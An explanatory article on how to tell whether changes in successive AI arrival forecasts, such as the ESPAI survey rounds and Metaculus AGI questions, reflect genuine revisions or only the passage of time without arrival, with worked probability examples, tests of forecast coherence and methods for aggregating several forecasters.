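# Separating elapsed-time effects from genuine updating in successive AI timeline forecasts

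## How AI arrival forecasts are stated and why two of them are hard to compare

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will first reach a stated level of ability, usually at or above that of human workers. Researchers have surveyed AI experts on this question since at least 2009, and several groups have now answered it more than once. When the forecast date comes nearer, readers tend to take this as a sign that informed people expect AI sooner than they did before. How far that inference holds depends on how much the forecast would have moved anyway because time had passed and the AI had not arrived.

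The best-known series of forecasts comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators first ran in 2016 and repeated in 2022 and 2023. It covers high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the pooled answers of machine learning researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

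The forecast date barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, but this may hide a real change of opinion, or a change in who was answering. The 2016 respondents had put some probability on HLMI arriving before the 2022 round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years, or by 2025. Someone who held the 2016 view and learned nothing afterwards except that HLMI had not come should have given a date later than 2061 by 2022, because the probability on the years that had passed would have shifted to later ones. The 2022 respondents gave a slightly earlier date. Only about fourteen months passed between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so elapsed time can explain little of the thirteen-year move between them.

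### One forecast as a curve

A single year is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. An arrival distribution states the belief in full by giving the forecaster's probabilities for every possible date on which the AI first exists. Suppose that in January 2020 a hypothetical forecaster puts 25% on the 2020s, 25% on the 2030s, 15% on the 2040s, 10% on the 2050s and the remaining 25% on 2060 or later, including the possibility that the AI never arrives. Adding these probabilities from the earliest date onward produces a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the AI will have arrived by each date. In this example, it is 25% at the start of 2030, 50% at the start of 2040, 65% at the start of 2050 and 75% at the start of 2060. A cumulative curve can rise or stay level but never fall, and it need not reach 100%.

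The median arrival date is the date at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 2040 in this case. The lower quartile is the date at which it crosses 25% (2030), and the upper quartile is the date at which it crosses 75% (2060). A median of 2040 means the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the AI will not have arrived by then, but it is easy to misread as the date on which she expects it. Her upper quartile is twice as far from the median as her lower one, and real forecasts are often skewed the same way. On the open forecasting site Metaculus, the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 2 May 2027 in mid-2025, with quartiles at 28 December 2025 and 9 May 2030. The display still showed a 0.1% probability for dates before March 2020, which had already passed.

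Each ESPAI respondent supplies three points, each pairing a probability with a number of years. Half of the respondents are given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and name the number of years until each applies; the other half are given three spans of years and name the probabilities. The analysts fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's points and then average the curves. The dates 2061, 2060 and 2047 are the medians of these averages, so they may not match any individual respondent's answer. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) recommends publishing two points, such as the 20% and 80% dates, rather than the median year alone, so that the spread stays visible.

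### Three ways to report the same change

The invented forecaster answers again in January 2030, when the AI has still not arrived. She now gives 35% by 2040, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2060.

| Quantity | January 2020 | January 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival date | 2040 | 2045 | 5 years later |
| Years remaining | 20 | 15 | 5 years fewer |
| Probability by 2040 | 50% | 35% | down 15 points |
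| Probability by 2060 | 75% | 80% | up 5 points |

Years remaining means the median arrival date minus the date of the forecast. If a forecaster's median moves five years later between her 2020 and 2030 forecasts, her years remaining fall by five. One journalist could truthfully report that she has pushed AI's arrival back by five years, and another that she now thinks it is five years closer. A third could report that her probability of arrival by a fixed year has risen or fallen, depending on the year chosen. We can't tell from any of these figures whether she has changed her mind. We also need to know what her 2020 forecast implied she should predict in 2030 if AI had not arrived by then.

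AI Impacts has described the same change in its survey results in two ways. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) put HLMI 37 years away, in 2059, against 45 years in the 2016 survey, and called the timeline "about eight years shorter". Six of those eight years were the time between the surveys, and the other two were the move from 2061 to 2059, a date that the later paper gives as 2060. When the 2023 results came out, AI Impacts wrote that the HLMI forecast "had only shifted about a year" between 2016 and 2022. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first measures the change in the years remaining until HLMI and the second measures the change in its expected date. A reader who saw only one of them would get a very different idea of what researchers had been thinking than a reader who saw only the other.

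The 10% date for HLMI moved four years later, from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2029 in the 2022 survey, while the 50% date moved one year earlier. So the probability of HLMI by 2025 fell between the two surveys and the probability by 2060 rose slightly, though neither publication makes this comparison.

People commonly state large changes in forecasts as changes in years remaining. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers-advice organisation, reports that the average Metaculus estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI) fell from 50 years to five in four years. Elapsed time accounts for only four years of that 45-year drop, so the choice of measure matters much less there. Survey questions can cause a related problem because, as Adamczewski points out, a question about a fixed number of years refers to a different calendar year each time. "Within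 ten years" meant by 2026 in the first ESPAI and by 2033 in the third, so the same answer in both surveys would not be the same forecast.

### Who forecasts more than once

The ESPAI surveys a new sample each round, inviting researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It received 352 replies in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Successive forecasts therefore come mostly from different people.

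A panel surveys the same people more than once. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) included some of the 2016 respondents in a survey in late 2019, so their earlier and later answers can be compared. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month.

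Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus and revise it at any time, and the site combines the entries into a running community estimate. The group of forecasters also changes. The Decoder, a trade publication, reported that the number of forecasters on one AGI question had grown from about 20 to 747.

Some individuals also publish their revisions, often with reasons, which surveys seldom record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites the analyst Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 put the median around 2050 and two years later published an update of her personal timelines. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his forecasts from March 2025 and judged them too slow.

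### What the dates refer to

Two forecasts can differ because they concern different events, and the labels used in this field are an unreliable guide to which event is meant. The HLMI question excludes tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and concerns feasibility rather than adoption. Respondents must also assume that science continues without major disruption, so the resulting date is conditional and leaves out whatever probability they give to a war or a collapse that stops research.

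Other respondents to the same survey, chosen at random, forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 they gave FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the date the other group gave for HLMI. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022, even though FAOL would seem to
 come no later than HLMI, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

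Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ by seven decades. They note that the assumption of undisrupted science precedes only the HLMI question, and that FAOL respondents first consider four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then try to name one that would be among the last to be automated. Either difference could matter, though neither looks big enough to account for the gap. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may imagine humans keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, but FAOL respondents are told to set such human advantages aside. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment. Like the HLMI question, the FAOL question is about feasibility, not adoption.

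The two Metaculus questions replace a general definition with lists of tests. The site's user Anthony (2020) posed the weak AGI question, on the first "weakly general" system, in January of that year. According to the forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, which reproduces both lists, a weakly general system must:

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
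- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

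The strong AGI question, on the first "general" system, sets harder tests:

- a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio;
- the assembly of a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions;
- at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- 90% accuracy at the first attempt on interview-level programming problems.

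A machine could pass all of these tests and still be unable to do most jobs. 80,000 Hours considers the strong definition too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other abilities, and too loose because it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas. Both questions also depend on a public announcement, whereas HLMI depends only on feasibility. The two questions' forecasts also differ. In late October 2025, the median was October 2027 for the weak question and June 2033 for the strong one.

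The interval between those two medians is not a forecast of the gap. In the forum post, subtracting the medians at the time gave about 57 months, while a separate Metaculus question on the gap stood at about 26 months. A commenter partly explained the discrepancy by noting that the median of a difference need not equal the difference of two medians, even when the same people answer all three questions consistently.

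Forecasts that use the same label can still describe different events. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and found a median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) of around 2040 to 2050. It defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, gave a date of 2061 but deliberately set a higher bar for HLMI, so the gap of a decade or two doesn't by itself show that experts had grown more cautious. The 2019 survey used a different wording, "every or almost every task", and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI rounds.

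### Where a change can come from

Even when the label and the definition match, the later forecast may differ because forecasters have seen new evidence. Most readers assume that any change has this cause. ChatGPT, for example, was released between the 2022 and 2023 rounds and very likely changed some forecasters' estimates.

Correcting or changing the method of analysis can move a forecast date without any new evidence. Adamczewski reanalyzed the same 2023 survey answers by combining the HLMI and FAOL responses, using medians instead of averages, and fitting more flexible curves, and got a 50% date of 2073.

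Turnover, a change in who is forecasting between one round and the next, can also shift the pooled date even if no researcher changes their opinion. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74, so a different mix of the two groups would move the pooled date. The 2023 round drew on six publication venues, up from two in 2022. Respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions, so this change is unlikely to have caused the thirteen-year drop.

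Question wording can also have a large effect on forecasts. In 2023, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, while those who named probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. That gap is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The ESPAI limits this effect by using both forms in every round and keeping the questions nearly identical, although AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists changes to their order and flow.

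Unlike all of these, elapsed time has an effect that can be calculated from the earlier forecast alone, by removing the dates that have passed and rescaling the remaining probability to 100%.

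## Calculating how far a forecast should move when nothing has arrived

Suppose a forecaster stated her distribution over AI arrival dates some years ago and has since learned only that the AI has not arrived. Her probability of arrival by each future date should now be the probability her original distribution gives to arrival by that date, conditional on the AI not having arrived by today.

### The carried-forward forecast

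Let F be her earlier cumulative curve, so that F(t) is the probability she gave to arrival by date t, and let s be the date of the later forecast. She had put F(s) on the years that have now passed. She had put F(t) − F(s) on the stretch between s and some later date t, and 1 − F(s) on everything after s, including the possibility that the AI never arrives. The carried-forward forecast is the share of this remaining probability that falls before t:

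G(t) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

Rescaling keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining dates the same. If the forecaster used to think the AI was twice as likely to arrive in 2035 as in 2055, she should still think so in 2030. The AI would be absent in 2030 in either case, so its absence isn't evidence for one date over the other.

Setting G(t) to one half gives F(t) = (1 + F(s))/2, so the new median is the date at which the old curve reaches that value. If 20% of her probability lay on the elapsed years, her new median should be her old 60% date. Other percentiles work the same way. The new 10% date, for example, is where the old curve reaches F(s) + 0.1 × (1 − F(s)).

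A forecaster who gives some probability to "never" can end up without a median arrival date. If she starts with 30% on never, that rises to 50% once the dates that held 40% of her probability have passed without arrival, because 30 is half of the remaining 60. If she then assigned any probability to dates that also pass without arrival, never rises above 50%, and she no longer has a median because she gives arrival by any future date less than a 50% chance.

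### Splitting an observed change

If a quantity is A in the earlier forecast, C in the carried-forward forecast and B in the later forecast she actually gives, then the elapsed-time part of the change is C − A and the revision part is B − C. The two parts always add up to the observed change, B − A.

The hypothetical forecaster who answered in January 2020 and again in January 2030 gave the 2020s a 25% probability in her first forecast. Her carried-forward median is the 62.5% point of that forecast, which lies in the 2040s.

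| Quantity | 2020 forecast | Carried forward to 2030 | 2030 forecast | Elapsed-time part | Revision part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival date | 2040 | 2048.3 | 2045 | 8.3 years later | 3.3 years earlier |
| Years remaining | 20 | 18.3 | 15 | 1.7 fewer | 3.3 fewer |
| Probability by 2040 | 50% | 33.3% | 35% | down 16.7 points | up 1.7 points |
| Probability by 2060 | 75% | 66.7% | 80% | down 8.3 points | up 13.3 points |

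Her median moved five years later, but it would have moved a little over three years further if she had learned only that the AI had not arrived. She had therefore become more optimistic about when it would arrive. Every row shows the same revision. Her probability for 2040 fell by 15 points, but the passage of time alone would have lowered it slightly more.

The figure of 2048.3 assumes that the 15 percentage points between her 50% at the start of 2040 and her 65% at the start of 2050 are spread evenly over the decade. If she meant most of them to fall in the first few years, the carried-forward median could be 2043, and the revision to 2045 would then count as two years later. The probabilities by 2040 and 2060 don't depend on this assumption, since she stated both outright. Where a source publishes only two or three points of a curve, the separation of elapsed-time effects from genuine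 updating is most reliable at those points.

### Why non-arrival cannot bring the date closer

Subtracting the carried-forward curve from the original one gives

F(t) − G(t) = F(s) × (1 − F(t)) / (1 − F(s))

for any t after s. No factor on the right can be negative, so G(t) is never higher than F(t). Non-arrival alone cannot raise the probability of arrival by a fixed year. And since the carried-forward curve lies on or below the old one everywhere, it cannot reach 50% any sooner, so non-arrival alone cannot move the median earlier either. The two curves coincide only if she had given the elapsed years no chance at all, or at dates by which she was already certain of arrival.

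This result settles some cases without any calculation. If a forecaster's median moves from 2045 to 2042, she has revised it by at least three years, and by more if the elapsed years held enough probability to push the carried-forward median past 2045. If her median stays the same when elapsed time would have moved it later, she has also revised toward earlier arrival. Only a move to a later date is ambiguous, because it could be smaller than, equal to or larger than the shift due to elapsed time. The proof concerns one person's curve for one event, and pooling many forecasters adds complications.

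For a rough estimate, a full curve is unnecessary. The new median sits where the old curve reaches (1 + F(s))/2, which is F(s)/2 above the halfway mark. So the curve has to climb by a further F(s)/2 after the old median, and how long that takes depends on its steepness there. If f(m) is the density at the median, meaning the probability per year around that date, then for small F(s)

shift in the median ≈ F(s) / (2 × f(m))

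A forecaster who had put 6% on the elapsed years and about 2% on each year near her median should move the median later by 0.06 / (2 × 0.02), or a year and a half. Most arrival forecasts give less probability to each year further past the median, so this approximation tends to underestimate the shift somewhat.

### Three forecasts after six years without arrival

How far the median should move depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The three forecasts below are invented, and their dates are given in years from the original forecast.

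Someone who spreads her probability evenly over the next 40 years starts with a median of 20 years. If six years pass with no arrival, 6/40, or 15%, of the original probability is ruled out. Half of the remaining 85% is 42.5%, so the new median is the old 57.5% point, which is 23 years after the original forecast.

Another forecaster thinks that the hazard, the chance that the AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived earlier, is a constant 2%. Her probability that it has not arrived after t years is 0.98^t, which falls to one half at 34.3 years. If six years pass without arrival, her median is still 34.3 years away because the hazard has not changed, so it is now 40.3 years after the original forecast.

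The last forecast has a long tail. Its probability of non-arrival after t years, which statisticians call the survival function, is 10/(10 + t). This equals one half at t = 10, the original median. After six years it is 10/16, or 62.5%. If nothing has arrived by then, the new median is the point where the function falls to half that value, 31.25%. This happens when 10 + t = 32, at t = 22.

| Forecast | Probability used up | Median before | Median after | Shift | Approximate shift | Years remaining |
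|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 40 years | 15% | 20 | 23 | 3 | 3 | 20, then 17 |
| Constant 2% hazard | 11.4% | 34.3 | 40.3 | 6 | 5.7 | 34.3, then 34.3 |
| Long-tailed | 37.5% | 10 | 22 | 12 | 7.5 | 10, then 16 |

The approximation is exact for the uniform curve, whose density is constant. It is poor for the long-tailed curve, which has already lost more than a third of its probability and whose density is falling fast.

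The differences come from how the hazard changes over time. The hazard accumulated between any date and the median calculated from that date is always the amount that halves the chance of non-arrival. When a year passes without arrival, that year's hazard drops out of the total, and the median must move later to add the same amount back. So for each year of waiting, the median moves later by the current hazard divided by the hazard at the median, in years. Under the uniform forecast, the hazard is 2.5% a year at the outset and 5% at the median, so the median moves half a year later per year. Under a constant hazard, it moves one year later per year. Under the long-tailed forecast, the hazard falls from 10% at the outset to 5% at the median, so the median moves two years later per year.

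A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard will give the same number of years remaining in every forecast without changing her mind. If her distribution has a long tail, the number will grow each time. It will fall by the full time elapsed only if she had ruled out arrival in that interval. So people who mock a technology for always being twenty years away may be wrong to assume that its forecasters keep changing their minds.

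Two familiar lines of reasoning lead to long tails of this kind. One is Lindy's law, the observation that things that do not wear out, such as technologies, have a longer expected future the older they are. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on the lifetimes of signals from alien technology, shows that if expected remaining life is proportional to age, the result is a power law, in which the density falls as a fixed power of age, with an exponent above 2. The invented forecast has an exponent of exactly 2, so the mean wait is infinite, but the median still follows Lindy's law. If we date the effort to build the AI from ten years before the forecast, the median wait always equals the effort's age.

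The other route is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success and starts by regarding every value of that chance as equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). A person who applies this after nine failed years gets the survival function 10/(10 + t) exactly. Her chance for the coming year is one in 11, and after six more failures it is one in 17. In his 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson found severe problems with using the plain rule for AGI and proposed a family of update rules that includes it as a special case. The user supplies a chance of success for the first year of AI research and a second number that governs how quickly failures should lower the estimate, as the research group Epoch AI explains in its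 guide to the report. Davidson then updated these rules on the failure to develop AGI by 2020.

In both constructions, the forecaster learns from non-arrival that the problem is probably harder than she thought. This change still belongs to the elapsed-time part, because her original curve already accounted for it. She gave the curve a long tail because she knew she would draw this conclusion if the years passed without an arrival.

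### What counts as nothing happening

The formula conditions only on the AI not having arrived. Forecasters also watch for earlier signs, such as a machine that can do a week of programming unsupervised, and they learn from the absence of these signs as well as their appearance.

Suppose a forecaster in 2020 thinks AI research is equally likely to be on a fast course or a slow one. On the fast course, a certain precursor has an 80% chance of appearing by 2026, and the AI itself, which always comes after the precursor, has a 10% chance of arriving by then. On the slow course, the precursor has a 10% chance of appearing by 2026 and the AI has no chance. If the AI has not arrived by 2026, she gives it an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 on the fast course and a 20% chance on the slow one, whether or not the precursor has appeared.

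| What she knows | Probability of the fast course | Probability of AI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| In 2020, nothing yet | 50% | 51% |
| In 2026, no AI | 47% | 48% |
| In 2026, no AI and no precursor | 18% | 31% |
| In 2026, no AI, but the precursor has appeared | 88% | 73% |

Non-arrival by itself hardly changes her probability, while the missing precursor changes it a great deal, though a casual observer would describe both as six years in which nothing happened. The last row also shows a limit of the sign result, since her probability can rise well above where it began when she conditions on an early precursor as well as on non-arrival.

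The basic version of the split counts the missing precursor as news, so the fall from 48% to 31% goes into the revision part. An analyst could instead count it as part of elapsed time, since the 2020 views already implied the fall. Both choices are valid, but they answer different questions, and the second needs far more information. The basic version needs only the arrival curve, while the second requires the forecaster's joint probabilities for the precursor and the AI, which hardly anyone publishes. Taken to its limit, the second choice also defeats the purpose of the split. If the analyst conditions on everything a perfectly consistent forecaster has seen, no revision remains, because her earlier views already determined her response to each piece of evidence.

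Under the basic version, a forecaster can revise her forecast without abandoning her earlier way of thinking. The revision may be the reaction she would have predicted in advance. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15% because progress had been slower than its author had thought plausible.

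Even whether HLMI has arrived can be uncertain. Anyone can check for the public announcement that a Metaculus question requires, but a laboratory might in principle have HLMI without telling anyone. A forecaster who takes this possibility seriously should remove only the probability she gave to arrivals that she would have heard about by now.

### What coherence requires of the revisions

A coherent forecaster cannot expect her probability to be higher or lower, on average, later than it is today. If she did, she should adopt that expected probability now. This seems to conflict with the proof that the probability of arrival by a fixed year falls when nothing arrives, since she could have foreseen the fall that follows each year without an arrival.

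The rise in the forecast if the AI arrives offsets, on average, the fall if it doesn't. In January 2020 the invented forecaster gave 50% to arrival by 2040 and 25% to arrival by 2030. If the AI arrived by 2030, her probability for 2040 would rise to 100%. If it did not, her carried-forward probability would be 33.3%. The average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33.3%, which is 50%.

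News between 2020 and 2030 could move the forecaster's probability above or below 33.3%, but in 2020 she must expect it to average 33.3% across the cases where the AI has not arrived by 2030. If she had expected an average of 40%, her overall probability in 2020 would have been 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40, or 55%, and she should have said that instead of 50%. So for the probability of arrival by any fixed date, a forecaster must expect the revision part to average zero.

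A coherent forecaster can still expect to revise in one direction more often than the other. In the precursor example, if the AI is still missing in 2026, the odds are 55 to 40 that the precursor is missing too. She would revise down by about 17 points if the precursor is missing and up by about 24 if it has arrived. A coherent forecaster can therefore make several revisions in a row in the same direction.

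The averaging rule does not hold for medians. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will arrive within the next ten years, spread evenly, and a 40% chance that it will arrive between 50 and 150 years from now, also spread evenly. Her median is 8.3 years away. Tomorrow she will learn which of the two periods is correct, and her median will become either 5 years or 100, with an expected value of 43. Her expected median tomorrow is therefore more than thirty years later than her present one, even though she has made no error.

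A coherent forecaster's mean arrival date does equal the expected value of their later means, but the mean is little use for AI. It is undefined if the forecast puts any probability on "never", and infinite if the tail is as long as the one in the third case above. The probability of arrival by a fixed date is better for checking coherence, although people usually publish the median.

### Testing a series of revisions

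Coherence restricts what a forecaster expects her future probabilities to be, but an outsider sees only the one sequence of forecasts she makes. The averaging rule still limits how likely a large jump can be. If she gives AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, the chance that her probability will be 50% or more at a chosen later date can be at most 20%, since otherwise the average would exceed 10%. A big jump from a low starting point is therefore only mild evidence against her coherence, since a coherent forecaster could have up to a one-in-five chance of making it. Two further tests use the whole pattern of revisions.

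In 1987, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a standard for repeated forecasts of the same quantity. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) defines a forecast series under this standard as "weakly efficient" if each forecast is unbiased and uses the information in all the earlier ones. Such a series is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given its history, equals its current value. Its revisions should then average zero and be uncorrelated with one another.

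The typical failure this reveals is smoothing. A forecaster who dislikes large changes may move only halfway each time from her last forecast to the one the evidence supports. If an event should raise her probability from 30% to 50%, she will say 40%, then 45%, then 47.5%. One piece of news has produced three revisions in the same direction, and an observer who knew her habit could have predicted the last two.

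Nordhaus wrote about forecasts of a single number. Wilkinson and Ferro credit Mitchell with the version that suits AI timelines, which tracks the probability that successive forecasts give to a chosen event, such as arrival by 2040. They also propose their own test for whole distributions, in which they draw a date at random from the later forecast and find its percentile in the earlier one. If the forecaster is coherent, these percentiles will be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each will be independent of the one before. The test can also reveal distributions that are too wide, even when they are centered correctly.

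This analysis reveals little when applied to one person's published AI forecasts. Four forecasts give only three revisions, which form two consecutive pairs. A correlation computed from two pairs is always plus or minus one, if it is defined, whatever the forecaster's habits. Even for longer series, Wilkinson and Ferro note that one can assess Nordhaus's property but cannot formally test it without further assumptions about the revisions.

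A series of AI forecasts that is still running comes from a world in which the AI has not arrived, so it lacks the jumps to 100% that would balance the declines in years without arrival. The probability of arrival by a fixed date will therefore tend to fall year after year, and these raw changes can look just like smoothing. Carrying each forecast forward to the date of the next and testing only the revisions avoids this problem, because the revisions must average zero given non-arrival.

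Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how much a person's beliefs move with how much more certain she becomes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at either end. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. To see why, take one step from p to q. Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

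(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

and because q must average p, the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive when a probability moves back toward 50%, so the test picks up people who repeatedly change their minds without getting any closer to an answer. It can never detect an error in a step that begins at exactly 50%. In a series without arrival, each step should again start from the carried-forward probability, since that is the value around which q must average.

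A single series can fail this test by moving too much. A forecaster who starts at 50% has an initial uncertainty of 0.25, so her total movement must average no more than 0.25, and a simple bound shows that it exceeds 5 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin lower that cutoff to about 2.07 with a more complicated proof and suspect that the true figure is nearer 1.31. A swing of 20 percentage points adds only 0.04, so it would take more than fifty such swings to pass the 2.07 cutoff. Hardly any individual has published that many AI forecasts, though the Metaculus community estimates form much longer series.

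Too little movement in one series of forecasts does not prove that the forecaster is sluggish, because a sensible forecaster in a quiet period can produce the same record. Augenblick and Rabin show this with a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. With three days left and an even chance of a gaffe each day, an observer gives him a one-in-eight chance of winning. Each day without a gaffe doubles that chance, to a quarter, a half and finally certainty. If the same total risk is spread over many more days, his chances rise in tiny steps for as long as he avoids a gaffe, with very little total movement, although the observer is entirely rational. The probability that AI arrives by a fixed year follows the same pattern in reverse, falling slowly until either the AI appears or the deadline passes.

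A published series of dates is even harder to fault. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be highly likely under some process if nothing is known about the spread around those values. A person whose expected date moves from 2040 to 2030 and then to 2045 might be overreacting, or might have a distribution so wide that these moves are small by comparison. This is another reason to follow Adamczewski's advice and publish two points on the curve instead of one.

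The tests work better with many series of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to the forecasts of 3,408 volunteers, who predicted 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty warranted. Random error in reported probabilities also inflates movement, but they calculated that the error would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half.

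However, a single total for a series of forecasts can come out about right because opposite errors cancel. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they may overreact to an uneventful year and underreact to a striking new system.

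Augenblick and Rabin also simulated forecasters with known faults. With 100 series, the movement test detected mild overreaction 62% of the time, compared with 14% for the best test based on correlated revisions. With ten series, the movement test's detection rate was only 10%. Neither kind of test reliably detected forecasters who began with the wrong probability but responded correctly to all later evidence. At 100 series, the movement test flagged them in 6% of trials, about the rate of false alarms, while a simple check of whether the average change was zero flagged them in 52%. Someone whose 2016 forecast put AI much too late but who has updated correctly since would be a forecaster of this kind, and one series of revisions would seldom be enough to detect the initial error.

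## Applying the calculation to groups of forecasters

The single curve published from a survey is usually the average of the respondents' individual curves. An analyst can carry such a forecast forward in two ways. She can remove the elapsed years from each person's curve, rescale it and then average the results, or she can average the original curves first and update the average as if it were one person's forecast. The choice can change the elapsed-time effect by decades.

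### Two forecasters and five years without arrival

Suppose one forecaster thinks the hazard is a constant 20% a year and another thinks it is a constant 1%. If these rates apply continuously, their chances of non-arrival after t years are e^(−0.2t) and e^(−0.01t), and their medians are 3.5 and 69 years away. The average of the two curves has a median of 11.2 years.

Five years then pass without arrival. Neither forecaster's hazard has changed, so each curve keeps its shape but starts five years later. The average of the two updated curves also shifts five years later, and so does its median. Updating the averaged curve instead moves the median later by about 30 years.

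| Stage | Median, in years from the first forecast | Years remaining | Weight on the 20% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 11.2 | 11.2 | 50% |
| Five years on, each curve updated and then averaged | 16.2 | 11.2 | 50% |
| Five years on, averaged curve updated | 41.7 | 36.7 | 28% |

The second method gives less weight to the forecaster who expected early arrival, because she had given only a 37% chance of five years without the AI, while the other had given 95%. In general, updating the average produces an average of the individual carried-forward curves, weighted in proportion to 1 − F(s), the probability each person had given to the AI still being absent. The two methods give the same result if 1 − F(s) was the same for everyone.

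Suppose the pair forecast again after the five years, and the median of their new average falls 25 years after the first forecast. They have revised their forecast almost nine years later if it is measured against 16.2, but almost 17 years earlier if it is measured against 41.7. So the choice of method can decide whether the group appears to have become more or less optimistic.

### Polls and single reasoners

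A repeated poll matches the first method because the pollster asks each person again and counts every answer equally, however badly that person's earlier forecast did. If the respondents have learned only that the AI has not arrived, the second poll will show the average of their separately updated curves.

The second method suits one reasoner who consults the experts and gives each some chance of being right. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, illustrates this with a disease outbreak. Alice gives 90% to no outbreak and 10% to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When an outbreak occurs, Alice must become certain that it is mild. A decision-maker who trusts both experts equally and looks only at their updated opinions will split her belief evenly between mild and severe. If she instead averages their original opinions and then updates the average, she gives a mild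 outbreak only a 1 in 11 chance, because Alice had thought any outbreak unlikely. Yang argues that the decision-maker has good reason to use Alice's low initial probability for an outbreak as information about her reliability.

Logarithmic pooling is an averaging formula that gives the same answer in either order. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes that statisticians call this property being "externally Bayesian". For each date, the formula raises each expert's probability to a power that serves as the expert's weight and multiplies the results together. It then rescales the products so that they total 100% across all dates. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) points out that an analyst using this method can eliminate possibilities before or after pooling without affecting the outcome. For the invented pair with equal weights, it gives a constant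 hazard of 10.5% and a median 6.6 years away. After five years without arrival, the median date is five years later under either order.

This consistency has a drawback. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that logarithmic pooling can give a combined event a different probability from the sum of its parts. For example, pooling the chance of arrival in the 2030s might give a different figure from pooling each year separately and adding the results. Yang proves a broader limit. If the aggregate must respect any preference that all the experts share, and must value an option more highly whenever all of them do, then the two orders always agree only if the aggregate copies a single expert.

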